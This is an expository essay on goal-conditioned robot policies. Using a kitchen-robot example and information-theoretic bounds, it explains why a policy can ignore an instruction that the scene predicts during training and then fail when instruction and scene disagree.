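# Ignoring a predictable goal input: optimal in training, wrong when goals and contexts come apart

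## Policies that receive their goal as an input

A goal-conditioned policy is a rule for choosing actions that takes a goal as one of its inputs. An ordinary policy maps a situation to an action, such as braking when a car's camera shows a red light. A goal-conditioned policy also uses the goal, so the same view of a junction can lead to a left turn on one trip and a right turn on the next. The usual notation, which *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned RL Algorithms and Research* (2024) also uses, is π(a|s,g), the probability that the policy π chooses action a when it observes state s and receives goal g. The state is everything the policy observes apart from the goal, and is also called the "scene" or "context".

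In most of the research, the goal is a state for the system to reach, such as a position in a maze, but it can also be a sentence, a picture of the desired result, or a code for one of a few commands. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) cites a 1993 work by Kaelbling for the general idea of giving a policy its goal as an input, and counts a 1992 system by Dayan and Hinton as an early instance. Roboticists now use this approach widely, and *DynaGuide* (2025) lists it as a common way to influence what a robot does.

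Designers supply a goal input so that someone can redirect the finished system without retraining it. For example, in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017) trained networks to drive by copying human drivers. A network that sees only the road can learn to keep its lane, but at a junction the camera image does not determine which way the driver went, and a passenger cannot tell the network where to go. So the researchers added a command (follow the road, left, straight on, right), which the human driver entered with buttons on the steering wheel during data collection. In the simulated town used for training, plain imitation completed 20% of the test trips, while the better of the two designs that took commands completed 88%.

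At a junction, then, the command provides information that the picture does not. The problem arises when the command is predictable from the picture alone. If that is true throughout training, a policy might achieve the best possible score without using its goal input, and the problem might go unnoticed until a user asks for something that the situation does not suggest.

### A kitchen robot with two scenes

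Imagine a kitchen robot that works in two places. In scene A its camera shows a cup on a table. In scene B it shows a closed drawer. The robot receives one of two instructions, "fetch the cup" or "open the drawer". Suppose there is also a drawer somewhere in the background of scene A, and a cup at the edge of scene B, so that the robot could physically carry out either instruction in either place. In training, though, scenes and instructions only ever come in two pairs:

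| | "fetch the cup" | "open the drawer" |
|---|---|---|
| Scene A (cup on a table) | half of all demonstrations | none |
| Scene B (closed drawer) | none | half of all demonstrations |

Goals are coupled to states when the state predicts the goal, and here it does so perfectly. The context-typical goal of a state s, written h(s), is the goal that accompanied s in training, so h(A) is "fetch the cup" and h(B) is "open the drawer". A conflict case is an input whose goal differs from h(s), such as when the robot is in scene A but the user asks it to open the drawer.

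The robot has encountered scene A and the drawer instruction many times, but never together. This new combination is less demanding than an entirely unfamiliar goal, which goal-conditioned policies are not prepared for, according to *DynaGuide*.

A goal-reading policy acts on the instruction it receives, whatever the scene suggests, while a goal-blind policy acts on the scene alone. The goal-blind policy fetches the cup in scene A and opens the drawer in scene B, and would do the same if the instruction were blank. Real systems can fall between the two. Goal-input neglect means that a policy's actions change little or not at all when the goal changes and the state stays the same.

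The example is exaggerated, but not wildly. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes robot datasets in which an operator repeats one task in a fixed scene, so when a cabinet is in view, the instruction is almost always "open the cabinet". *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a scene usually allows many tasks, but the demonstrations cover only a few of them.

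### Training by imitation and training by reward

There are two main ways to train such a robot. In imitation learning, a person or another program demonstrates the task and the policy learns to copy the demonstration. The simplest version, behavior cloning, trains the policy to predict the demonstrator's next action from the state and the goal. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) stress in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the learner sees no reward. The demonstrator also need not be especially good at the task.

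A common way to score the predictions is log loss. At each step the policy assigns probabilities to the possible actions, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the action that the demonstrator actually took:

L(π) = E[ −ln π(A|S,G) ]

S, G and A stand for the state, goal and action in a randomly chosen training example, and E for the average over all training examples. The loss on a step is 0 if the policy gave the demonstrated action probability 1, about 0.69 if that probability was 0.5, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. The loss depends only on these probabilities, so using G affects the loss only by changing them.

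Training by reward (reinforcement learning) drops the demonstrator. The robot tries things and collects points, and the goal helps determine what earns them. In the form that *PlanGAN* (2020) gives, the policy should maximize

E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁, g) ]

where R is the reward at step t and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. The kitchen robot might get one point when it has done what the instruction asked and nothing otherwise.

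*PlanGAN* samples the starting state and the goal separately, so the state at the first step gives no information about the goal. This independence comes from how the training is set up, and reward learning does not guarantee it. If a designer always gives the cup instruction in scene A and the drawer instruction in scene B, scene and goal are coupled just as in the table above, with rewards in place of demonstrations.

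### The best possible predictor

The Bayes-optimal predictor has the lowest possible expected loss on a given distribution. It is an ideal, defined without limits on data, network size or training time. Farnia and Tse (2016), in *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning*, define it as the rule that no other rule beats on any observation. Its output depends on the loss function. If a wrong guess loses one point and a right guess loses none, it names the most probable action. Under squared error it gives the average action, which is of little use at a fork in the road, where the average of left and right follows neither road. Under log loss it reports the true probability of each action given the input, and Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning*, point out that no other answer does as well.

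Even this ideal predictor can have a positive loss. Put it at a junction where half the drivers turn left and half turn right, and withhold the command. It can do no better than fifty-fifty, and it pays 0.69 every time. That unavoidable loss is the entropy of the action, a measure of how uncertain the action is:

H(A) = Σₐ p(a) ln(1/p(a))

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. The conditional entropy H(A|S) is the average uncertainty about the action that remains once the state is known. Jeon and Van Roy note that it is zero only when the state determines the action.

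One more quantity is needed, and it matters most for what follows. The conditional mutual information between action and goal, given the state, is how much the goal still tells an observer about the action once that observer has the state:

I(A;G|S) = H(A|S) − H(A|S,G)

At the junction, the driver's two choices are equally likely given the camera image, and the command determines which one the driver makes. The first term is 0.69 nats and the second is zero, so the command adds 0.69 nats of information about the choice. A clear and relevant instruction can add less, because the measure includes only information that the state does not already provide.

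### When training and use differ

A trained policy is eventually used in conditions that differ from those of its training. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, defines distribution shift as any difference between the distributions of training and test data, and sorts shifts by what changes. In the kitchen example, the right response to an instruction is the same in either scene, so "open the drawer" always means to open the drawer. Only the mix of inputs changes, which statisticians call covariate shift.

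Image recognition offers a closer parallel. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes a training set in which every square is red, every ellipse yellow and every heart blue, followed by a test set in which shapes and colors combine freely. A classifier that had learned the colors would give the same answers in training as one that had learned the shapes, and the two would differ only on new combinations, such as a blue square. Goals and states decouple in the same way when the state no longer predicts the goal.

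Farnia and Tse observe that the optimal rule depends only on how the target relates to the input, so it remains optimal if some inputs become more common. For example, the best policy stays the same if the robot goes to scene A nine times in ten instead of five. But this holds only for the support of the training data, meaning the state and goal pairs that have positive probability in training. The two empty cells of the table lie outside it, so no demonstration shows what to do there and no prediction about them adds to the training loss.

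Roboticists also worry about a different distribution shift. Foster and colleagues describe how a small error can carry an imitating policy into states that the demonstrator never visited, where it then makes larger errors. A conflict case can arise without any error by the policy, when the user asks for a goal other than the one the context predicts.

### Three claims and two consequences

The argument about the kitchen robot has three parts. They tend to travel together, but each could fail while the others stand.

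1. Ignoring the goal costs nothing in training. With the pairs in the table, a goal-blind policy reaches the same loss as a goal-reading one, or collects the same reward. This looks obvious for two scenes and two instructions. It is less obvious for real data, where the state usually predicts the goal well but not perfectly, and where a handful of exceptions might or might not be enough to make the goal worth using.

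2. The neglect is therefore no fault of the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters to lower its loss. If a goal-blind policy is already at the minimum, a better optimizer has nothing to improve. The "therefore" deserves some suspicion, however. A goal-reading policy sits at the same minimum, so something else has to favor one over the other: an inductive bias, which is whatever makes a training method prefer one solution among several that fit the data equally well. A network might also neglect a goal that *would* have lowered its loss. Codevilla and colleagues already warned that their simpler driving network "is not forced to take the commands into account", and that was for commands that mattered.

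3. Harm appears only when goals and states decouple. As long as every scene comes with its usual instruction, the two policies do the same things, and fresh test examples of the same kind cannot tell them apart. The first request for the drawer in scene A can. Experiments on vision-language-action models (VLAs), robot policies that turn camera images and an instruction into motor actions, suggest that this is a practical worry: Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, found that three of the six they tested kept going to the place of the scene's original task after the instruction changed.

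If this is right, the system's behavior seems to become effectively fixed. A user can still type in a goal, but it no longer affects what the system does, so the user can't redirect the system without retraining it. The fixed part is the rule that leads from scenes to actions. The goal-blind robot still fetches cups in one place and opens drawers in another, so it takes further argument to show that it has a fixed *goal*.

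The other proposed consequence of neglecting the goal input is goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays capable in new situations but acts as if it pursued a goal other than the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with a failure of capability, in which the system stops doing anything sensible. A robot that freezes when someone asks for the drawer in scene A has failed in capability, whereas one that turns smoothly to the table and brings the cup looks more like a case of goal misgeneralization.

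Under the definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), the robot's failure counts as goal misgeneralization only if the robot could have opened that drawer, because the system must be capable of the intended task in the new setting. The definition doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally, which makes the label easier to apply. But the intended goal in the kitchen was to do whatever the instruction asked, whether that involved the cup or the drawer, and the goal one would have to attribute to the robot instead is something like "do what people usually want here".

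## Why ignoring a predictable goal costs no training loss

Under log loss, ignoring the goal input raises the lowest training loss a policy can reach by I(A;G|S), the conditional mutual information between action and goal given the state. This increase is zero when the state determines the goal.

### The gap under log loss

The best policy that uses both inputs is the Bayes-optimal predictor, which outputs the demonstrator's true action probabilities p(a|s,g) and has a loss of H(A|S,G). Any other probabilities give a higher loss, because the average log loss is a cross-entropy, which is never smaller than the entropy of the true distribution and equals it only if the predicted and true distributions are the same. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) relies on this standard fact.

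A goal-blind policy has to use one set of probabilities for every goal that comes up in state s. By the same fact, its best choice is p(a|s), the demonstrator's action probabilities in that state with all the goals pooled, and its loss is H(A|S). The gap between the two is

H(A|S) − H(A|S,G) = I(A;G|S)

In *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) define the benefit of an extra piece of information as this kind of difference, for any loss function. They then require that the benefit not increase when the quantity to be predicted is replaced with a summary that keeps everything relevant to the extra information. They prove that when that quantity has at least three possible values, only mutual information meets this requirement, up to a constant factor. This gives a reason beyond convenience to measure the benefit in log loss.

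The gap also has a ceiling. What the goal tells about the action equals what the action tells about the goal, so

I(A;G|S) = H(G|S) − H(G|S,A) ≤ H(G|S)

The inequality holds because the entropy of a choice from a list of instructions can't be negative. H(G|S) measures how uncertain the goal remains once the state is known. It does not involve actions, so we can bound the value of the goal input without knowing how the demonstrator acts. If g = h(s) throughout training, H(G|S) is zero and so is the gap.

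In the kitchen, the goal-reading and goal-blind policies can both reach zero loss. If the training data had contained all four combinations of scene and instruction equally often, the goal-blind policy could at best have assigned the cup and the drawer a probability of 0.5 each in every scene. Its loss would then have been 0.69 nats, while the goal-reading policy could still have reached zero.

The gap can be smaller than the ceiling. "Put the cup in the sink" and "put the cup on the shelf" both begin with grasping the cup, and during the grasp, knowing the instruction doesn't help predict the next movement, even if the instruction couldn't have been guessed from the scene. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *ReSteer* that the usual way of collecting robot data, one task at a time, makes language informative for only a small fraction of each demonstration.

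A policy can therefore fail often even when its extra loss per step is small. Suppose four objects lie on a table and each is equally likely to be the target. If a goal-blind policy sees the episode so far, its extra loss over the whole demonstration is at most ln 4, or 1.39 nats, because the goal is clear once the arm has clearly headed for one of the objects. Over 200 steps, that averages at most 0.007 nats per step. But if this policy controlled the arm, sampling actions from its own probabilities, it would go for the wrong object three times in four.

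### Squared error and reward

For perfectly coupled goals there is a shorter argument that needs no entropies. Take any goal-reading policy π, and wherever it would use g, give it h(s) instead:

π_blind(a|s) = π(a|s,h(s))

In training, g always equals h(s), so the two policies produce the same output on every example, and any loss computed from those outputs is also the same. This holds for mediocre policies as well as the best one, provided the network can compute h(s) from the state.

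This generality is useful because many robot policies do not train on log loss. Lian and colleagues, for instance, use a squared error to train the part of their model that generates movements. Under squared error, the best prediction is an average: E[A|S,G] for a policy that uses the goal and E[A|S] for one that doesn't. The gap in loss is

E[(A − E[A|S])²] − E[(A − E[A|S,G])²] = E[ Var( E[A|S,G] | S ) ]

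The right-hand side measures how far the average action moves when the goal changes but the state does not. For example, suppose a left turn is coded as −1 and a right turn as +1, and half the drivers at a junction go each way. The best prediction without the command is 0, which gives a loss of 1 every time. With the command, the loss is zero. If each state has only one goal, the goal can't change while the state stays fixed, so the gap between the two losses is zero.

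Whether a goal matters can depend on the loss. Suppose one command means "go straight" and another means "swerve around the obstacle, on either side at random". The average steering angle is the same for both, so a policy that ignores the goal does no worse under squared error, but it does worse under log loss. *On the Monotonicity of Information Aging* (2024) generalizes this by defining a conditional mutual information for any loss function as the drop in the best achievable loss from adding an input, which is never negative.

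When training uses rewards, the substitution has to work for whole episodes. If h(s) is the true goal at every state the policy visits, then π_blind chooses the same actions as π with the same probabilities, so it passes through the same states and earns the same return. It isn't enough for the first state to reveal the goal. For example, if the routes to the cup and the drawer share a corridor, the view in the corridor doesn't show which one is the goal, so a goal-blind policy without memory can take the wrong exit even though the starting scene revealed the goal.

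### A bound for robot data

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, applied this reasoning to vision-language-action models. They point out that a robot demonstration contains many camera frames but only one instruction, and that frames recorded under different instructions rarely look alike. They therefore assume that H(instruction|image) is at most a small number ε, from which it follows that

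loss(full) ≤ loss(vision only) ≤ loss(full) + ε

Here "full" means the best policy that uses both image and instruction, and "vision only" the best one that uses the image alone.

The bound depends on tasks rarely overlapping, which has to be checked for each dataset. Having many frames per instruction does not by itself make ε small. If someone filmed a thousand frames at the same table for each of ten instructions, the opening frames would still be compatible with all ten.

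Xu and colleagues checked this by training a classifier to predict the instruction from one randomly selected frame of a demonstration. They used a set of demonstrations from LIBERO, a widely used collection of simulated tabletop tasks, and a pick-and-place set of their own. The last column below gives the uncertainty about the instruction if every instruction were equally likely and the image gave no information. This assumes that all the figures are in nats.

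| Training set | Instructions | Estimated H(instruction\|image) | Without the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 10 | 1.6×10⁻⁹ | 2.30 |
| Pick-and-place | 75 | 7.2×10⁻² | 4.32 |

The pick-and-place figure is high only by comparison with LIBERO. It is less than 2% of the uncertainty that the image could have removed, and if it is right, a vision-only policy can come within 0.072 nats per step of the best possible loss. Xu and colleagues nevertheless treat the figure as high, and as a reason why policies trained on the pick-and-place set have to use language.

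### How far to trust the estimates

*Neural Joint Entropy Estimation* (2020) describes the standard way to estimate entropy with a classifier, which is to average the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. On fresh examples, this estimate tends to be too high because it is a cross-entropy, but an overestimate is safe for an upper bound such as ε. On the classifier's training examples, the estimate can be too low because the classifier may have memorized them. *Know Your Limits* (2025) proves that a model whose loss falls below the entropy of its data is overfitting.

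Xu and colleagues trained their classifier on each benchmark's training set and mention no held-out demonstrations. Camera positions and object layouts vary at random in the pick-and-place set, so a classifier could memorize the instruction that went with each demonstration's layout without learning anything that would help with a new scene.

The design of the pick-and-place set allows a rough check of the 0.072 average. Each scene contains four objects, and the software picks the target at random, so before the arm moves, the image should leave at least ln 4 = 1.39 nats of uncertainty about the target. For the average over all frames to be 0.072, only about one frame in twenty could be that ambiguous, and the others would have to leave no uncertainty. This might be true if the arm's first movements reveal the target, but memorization would produce the same average.

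The LIBERO figure indicates that the classifier was almost perfectly confident, so the image probably identifies the instruction nearly always in this set. But the figure is too small to measure how often images are ambiguous. A single frame that fitted two instructions equally well, among some 430 million that each fitted only one, would be enough to produce it, and the set's roughly 500 demonstrations contain far fewer frames than that.

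A network large enough to memorize individual demonstrations can keep its training loss low with little need for the instruction, even where the scene doesn't predict the goal. But it would do worse on new demonstrations than a policy that uses the goal, so an ordinary test set could show that it ignores the instruction, unless the scene itself predicts the goal.

Estimates can also be far too high. Lian and colleagues used their trained robot models to predict the words of the instruction from the image, on a part of LIBERO where ten tasks share one scene. The loss was 8.51 nats per token (a word or piece of a word) for a standard model and 9.47 for theirs, and they took the higher figure as a sign that their model had kept a healthy uncertainty about the task. But a choice among ten instructions carries at most 2.30 nats in total, regardless of their length, and the entropy of a dataset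 can't depend on the model used to measure it. Both figures mostly reflect how badly the models predicted text.

One can avoid the classifier by training a policy without the instruction and comparing its loss with that of a policy trained with it. Lian and colleagues did this on two large collections of real robot data, BridgeDataV2 and Fractal, and reached an action loss of 0.13 without the instruction and 0.08 with it. The loss without the instruction is about 60% higher, so the instruction did help predict actions in this data, although they call the two losses comparable. (These are squared errors, which can't be compared with the figures in nats.) Either model may also not have reached the lowest loss it could.

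### Four policies with the same loss

A goal-blind policy *can* reach the minimum, then, but it has company there. In the kitchen, two of the four combinations of scene and instruction never occur in training. If the robot always does one of its two tasks, and does so deterministically, there are two choices for each missing combination and so four policies with zero loss:

| Policy | Scene A, "open the drawer" | Scene B, "fetch the cup" |
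|---|---|---|
| Goal-reading | opens the drawer | fetches the cup |
| Goal-blind | fetches the cup | opens the drawer |
| Cup-favoring | fetches the cup | fetches the cup |
| Drawer-favoring | opens the drawer | opens the drawer |

The cup-favoring policy fetches the cup unless the scene and the instruction both point to the drawer, and the drawer-favoring policy does the drawer task unless both point to the cup. Each policy uses the goal input, because changing the instruction changes its behavior in one of the two scenes, but neither reliably follows the instruction.

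The number of policies tied at zero loss grows quickly with the number of scenes and instructions. With ten scenes, ten instructions and one instruction per scene, 90 of the 100 combinations are missing from training, and 10⁹⁰ deterministic policies have zero loss. These include one that always follows the instruction and one that relies only on the scene. We can't infer from this count how likely training is to find either one, because training does not select policies at random.

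Statisticians know the same problem from studies of cause and effect. Puli, Perotte and Ranganath (2021), in *Causal Estimation with Functional Confounders*, consider an outcome that depends on two inputs, one of which is a function of the other. In the notation used here, let the outcome be g + h(s), in data where g always equals h(s). Then every formula

α·g + β·h(s), with α + β = 2

fits the data perfectly. Setting α = 2 and β = 0 gives a rule that depends only on the stated goal, while α = 0 and β = 2 gives one that ignores it. With α = −1 and β = 3, the rule even moves in the opposite direction to the stated goal. In a conflict case with g = 1 and h(s) = 0, the prediction is α, which could be any number at all.

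Puli and colleagues add that a conditional expectation exists only where the combination of inputs has positive probability. This matters for any claim about what the Bayes-optimal predictor does in a conflict case. Under log loss, that predictor's output is p(a|s,g), the probability of the state, goal and action occurring together divided by the probability of the state and goal occurring together. If the state and goal have zero probability of occurring together in training, this is zero divided by zero, so the training distribution doesn't determine whether the optimal predictor uses the goal there. A learner with prior beliefs about how instructions usually work could still make a prediction, but it would be based on those beliefs and not on the demonstrations.

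### From "no cost" to "must ignore"

Some of the robotics literature draws a stronger conclusion. Lian and colleagues reason that if the image determines the instruction, the conditional mutual information between instruction and action has to vanish, and that this prevents the model from learning any dependence on the instruction beyond what the image already conveys. They support this with Bayes' rule, which in the present notation reads

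π(a|s,g) = p(g|a,s) · p(a|s) / p(g|s)

For the usual goal of a scene, p(g|a,s) and p(g|s) are both 1, so the policy reduces to p(a|s). For any other goal, p(g|s) is 0 and the formula is undefined. The formula therefore confirms that the instruction is redundant in training, but we can't use it to derive what happens when the instruction and the scene disagree.

The mutual information depends on which goals accompany which states as well as on the policy, so it is a mistake to treat it as a fixed property of the policy. For the goal-reading kitchen robot, I(A;G|S) is zero on the training pairs, since each scene has only one instruction. If a tester gives both instructions equally often in each scene, the same robot, with an unchanged network, has an I(A;G|S) of 0.69 nats, while the goal-blind robot stays at zero. Chen and colleagues measure robot policies in this second way, by holding the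 state fixed, trying different instructions, and estimating how much the distribution of actions changes. A policy that scored zero on their test would be ignoring the instruction at that state, but a zero in the training data means only that no demonstration gives the policy a reason to use the instruction.

Results from LIBERO-PRO, a modified version of LIBERO, also count against the stronger conclusion. One of its tests names a different object in a familiar scene, so a policy that repeats its training movements always fails. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the set of tasks that vary the objects, two well-known VLAs, OpenVLA and π₀, never succeeded, but the best version of the paper's own policy succeeded 17% of the time. All three had trained on LIBERO demonstrations after training on other robot data, so the 17% isn't evidence that LIBERO teaches a policy to follow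 instructions. It does show that training on demonstrations with predictable instructions need not remove that ability.

The argument so far shows that a model may ignore the goal. To conclude that it will, we must also assume an inductive bias toward the goal-blind solution. In their 2025 paper, Xu and colleagues say that the model ends up with the vision-only policy because that policy is simpler, since it leaves out the language input. In the 2026 paper, Xu and colleagues write that gradient descent is biased toward the vision-only policy when the part of the network that produces actions starts from random values. Neither paper derives this bias from the bound, and neither could, because the bound compares only the best achievable losses.

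The goal-blind policy isn't obviously simpler than one that reads the goal. It uses one fewer input, but it has to infer the scene's usual task from the image, while a goal-reading policy can take the task directly from the instruction. A better reason to expect training to favor the goal-blind policy might be that useful visual features develop early. The robot needs the image anyway to find the cup or the drawer handle, so training will develop visual features whether or not the policy uses the instruction, and those features may predict the task before the network has learned to use words. This argument depends on the order in which the network learns, which can't be determined from the minimum of the loss.

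## Exact, approximate and noisy prediction of the goal from the state

If the scene determines the instruction throughout training, a policy that ignores the goal can reach the same minimum loss as one that reads it. In real datasets, the scene rarely determines the instruction exactly, because users sometimes want something unusual and the recorded instruction is sometimes wrong. The optimal policy relies more on the instruction when unusual requests are common, and more on the scene when recording errors are.

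To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the kitchen robot makes one decision per episode, either to fetch the cup or to open the drawer, and scenes A and B are equally common.

### Rare conflict cases

Let δ be the share of training examples that are conflict cases, such as a request for the drawer in scene A, and suppose that the demonstrator always obeys the instruction. If δ is zero, the coupling is exact and both policies reach zero loss. If δ is slightly above zero, the coupling is approximate. The goal-reading policy still reaches zero loss, because the instruction still determines the action, but the goal-blind policy can't. The best it can do is to give the scene's usual task a probability of 1 − δ, for an average loss of

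δ ln(1/δ) + (1−δ) ln(1/(1−δ))

The goal-blind policy's loss equals the loss gap I(A;G|S), because the goal-reading policy has no loss. The last column below gives the goal-blind policy's loss, without further training, in a kitchen where half of all requests are conflict cases.

| Conflict cases in training (δ) | Goal-blind loss in training | Goal-blind loss when half the cases conflict |
|---|---|---|
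| 10% | 0.325 nats | 1.20 nats |
| 1% | 0.056 nats | 2.31 nats |
| 0.1% | 0.0079 nats | 3.45 nats |

So neglect is cheap in training when conflicts are rare, but it isn't Bayes-optimal for any δ above zero.

The policy trained with 1% conflict cases loses 0.01 nats on a usual request and 4.61 on a conflicting one, which averages to about 2.31 in the new kitchen. Its accuracy falls from 99% to 50%. A coin flip would be just as accurate but would lose only 0.69 nats, because it would never put 99% probability on the wrong choice. The goal-reading policy still loses nothing. When conflict cases are rarer in training, ignoring the instruction adds less loss during training but more in the new kitchen.

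An ordinary test set might not reveal the problem. If a tester draws 100 fresh examples from the training distribution with δ = 1%, there is a 37% chance that none of them is a conflict case, and a typical test set contains only one. To detect the problem reliably, the tester would have to collect conflict cases deliberately and score them separately.

Xu and colleagues (2025) give an example of this approximate coupling, in which a visible drawer makes an instruction to open or close it likely. The small remaining gap in loss also matters for their proposed remedy, which first trains a policy on images alone, then freezes it and trains additional layers that take in the instruction. They argue that any further fall in the loss has to come from language, so the gradient pushes the new layers to use it. But if the image-only policy is already as good as it can be, the new layers can reduce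 the loss by at most 0.056 nats at δ = 1%, and not at all under exact coupling.

### Wrong instructions

Now suppose the demonstrator knows the true goal and carries it out, but an annotator records the wrong instruction in a share η of cases, independently of the scene and the true goal. From here on, δ is the share of cases in which the *true* goal is unusual for the scene.

If the robot is in scene A and the instruction is "open the drawer", there are two explanations. The user may have wanted the cup, as usual, and the instruction is wrong, which has probability (1−δ)η. Or the user really wanted the drawer and the instruction is right, which has probability δ(1−η). The odds in favor of the cup are therefore

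(1−δ)η / (δ(1−η))

These odds are above 1 exactly when η > δ, so the optimal predictor follows the scene rather than the instruction whenever wrong instructions are more common than unusual goals. With δ = 1% and η = 2%, it gives the cup a probability of 67%. If only 0.5% of the instructions were wrong, that probability would be 33%, and the predictor would follow the instruction.

The rule also holds for more than two tasks. With ten possible instructions, the odds between the scene's usual goal and the stated goal are the same as with two, as long as unusual goals and labeling errors are both spread evenly over the other nine.

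The optimal predictor can favor the task the scene suggests and still use the instruction. In scene A, the instruction to open the drawer raises the drawer's probability from 1% to 33%. But a robot that always performs the most probable task would fetch the cup under either instruction, just as a robot that ignored its instructions would. If the first robot sampled from its probabilities instead, it would open the drawer one time in three when told to.

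The table below compares three policies for δ = 1% and η = 2%. Each policy assigns the probabilities that best fit the training data, given the inputs it uses. In the last column, unusual goals make up half of all cases, and the error rate stays at 2%.

| Inputs the policy uses | Loss in training | Loss after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 0.098 nats | 0.098 nats |
| Scene only | 0.056 nats | 2.31 nats |
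| Both (the training optimum) | 0.021 nats | 0.63 nats |

Relying on the instruction alone is the worst of the three choices in training, but no policy can do better after the change, because the scene no longer helps to predict the goal. When the instruction and the scene disagree, the probability that the user wants the scene's usual task is now 2%, but the trained policy still estimates it at 67%.

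Here the policy that is optimal in training is wrong after the change, so more data of the same kind would only bring the robot closer to 67%. By contrast, when conflict cases are rare but all the instructions are right, the goal-blind policy is merely close to the optimum, and a policy that did better on the training data would also do better after the change.

As long as the old frequencies hold, however, a robot that follows the scene picks the right task 99% of the time, against 98% for one that obeys literally. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) show more generally in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that when people give imperfect orders, a robot that infers what they want can always do better than one that carries out the literal order. They also examine how the inferring robot's performance degrades when its model of the person is wrong, and suggest that robots should err on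 the side of obedience. The kitchen example supports this advice. Literal obedience is one percentage point less accurate under the old frequencies, but after the change it is still right 98% of the time, while following the scene is right only half the time.

The η > δ rule also depends on the errors being independent of the scene. Suppose instead that the labeling software enters the scene's usual instruction whenever an annotator forgets to type one. These errors can hide conflict cases but never create false ones, so an unusual recorded instruction must be genuine. The optimal predictor therefore follows it, however many instructions annotators forget.

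### When the optimal policy survives a new mix of goals

The optimal predictor has the lowest possible expected log loss on each input separately. Tian (2024) uses this fact in the lecture slides *Lecture 3* to explain why the predictor can remain optimal when the inputs' frequencies change. The change affects only how much each input counts in the average loss, so no other predictor can achieve a lower average.

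In general, the optimal predictor remains optimal when the frequencies of state and goal pairs change if every pair is in the support of the training data, the model can represent the true probabilities, and it receives the goal without error.

Such a change is a covariate shift, since the right response to each input stays the same. In the first chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, a 2009 book edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, Storkey gives the example of predicting lung cancer from smoking habits. A smoking ban changes how many people smoke, but it doesn't change the risk, or the correct prediction, for a person whose habits stay the same.

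Storkey warns that a change in a hidden variable that affects both the input and the output can also alter how the output depends on the input. In the kitchen with labeling errors, the hidden variable is the true goal, which determines the demonstrator's action and, most of the time, the recorded instruction. When unusual goals become more common, the correct response to the same scene and the same words changes. The increase in unusual goals would be a covariate shift if the instructions were reliable, but it isn't one when they contain errors.

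#### Flexible and inflexible models

The survival of the optimum is a fact about an ideal predictor. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, ask how well a learner can do with a limited number of examples. Maximum likelihood estimation means choosing the model with the lowest log loss on the training data, and a "well-specified" model class is one that contains the true probabilities. For a broad range of such classes, they prove that plain maximum likelihood on the old data is as good as any method can be in the worst case, up to a constant factor. Apart from a logarithmic factor, their bound on the extra loss after the shift is proportional to

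Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n

Here n is the number of training examples. I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices for the training distribution (S) and the later distribution (T), and they measure how precisely an example from each distribution determines the model's parameters. Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

We can calculate the trace for the kitchen if the instructions are reliable, the demonstrator sometimes makes mistakes, so that no action has probability 0 or 1, and the model learns each of the four combinations of scene and instruction separately. If half the later cases are conflicts, the trace is 1/δ + 1/(1−δ). It would be 4 if the mix of cases were the same as in training. At δ = 1% it is about 101, so the same guarantee takes roughly 25 times as many demonstrations. At δ = 0.1% it takes about 250 times as many, and the bound grows without limit as δ approaches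 zero.

If the model class doesn't contain the true probabilities, plain maximum likelihood may produce a fit that suits only the training mix. The usual correction, which goes back to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira, weights each training example by the ratio of its input's frequency in use to its frequency in training. If δ is 1% and half the later cases will be conflicts, each conflict example gets a weight of 50 and each usual one about 0.5. For a policy with no goal input, this would change the probabilities in each scene to fifty-fifty and reduce the later loss from 2.31 nats to 0.69. Its accuracy would still be 50%, because weighting the examples doesn't add the missing input.

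Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are expressive enough to be approximately well-specified. That may be true of a VLA, but much of the evidence that weighting is unnecessary comes from theory that assumes the model is well-specified. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) notes that most of the relevant studies focus on model classes that contain the true function.

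#### Positivity

Researchers in causal inference, the study of how to estimate the effects of actions, have a name for the requirement about support. Dawid and Constantinou (2014), in *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability*, consider how to use records of past medical treatment to predict the results of a new treatment strategy. Their positivity condition is that for every event E,

P_new(E) > 0 ⇒ P_old(E) > 0

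so nothing can happen under the new strategy that had zero probability under the old practice. Without it, the old data leave some of the new cases undetermined, as they do for the first request for the drawer in scene A under exact coupling.

Besides positivity, Dawid and Constantinou require stability, which means that what follows a given history has the same probabilities under the new strategy as under the old practice. Stability can fail if the doctors acted on information missing from the records. A dataset with wrong instructions has a similar gap, because the demonstrator acted on a true goal that the dataset doesn't always contain.

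Rare conflict cases with reliable instructions meet both requirements. Dawid and Constantinou caution that, even then, estimating all the probabilities well might take vast quantities of data.

### Conflict cases that never make it into the data

A conflict case can have positive probability and still be absent from a particular set of demonstrations. If δ is 0.1% and the robot trains on 500 independent demonstrations, the chance that none of them is a conflict case is

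0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

If the robot's data include no conflict cases, they look the same as they would under exact coupling, and the goal-blind policy is again tied for the lowest loss on them. The robot would need about 3,000 demonstrations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one conflict case. Five hundred demonstrations is a realistic number, since the LIBERO set that Xu and colleagues examined is about that size.

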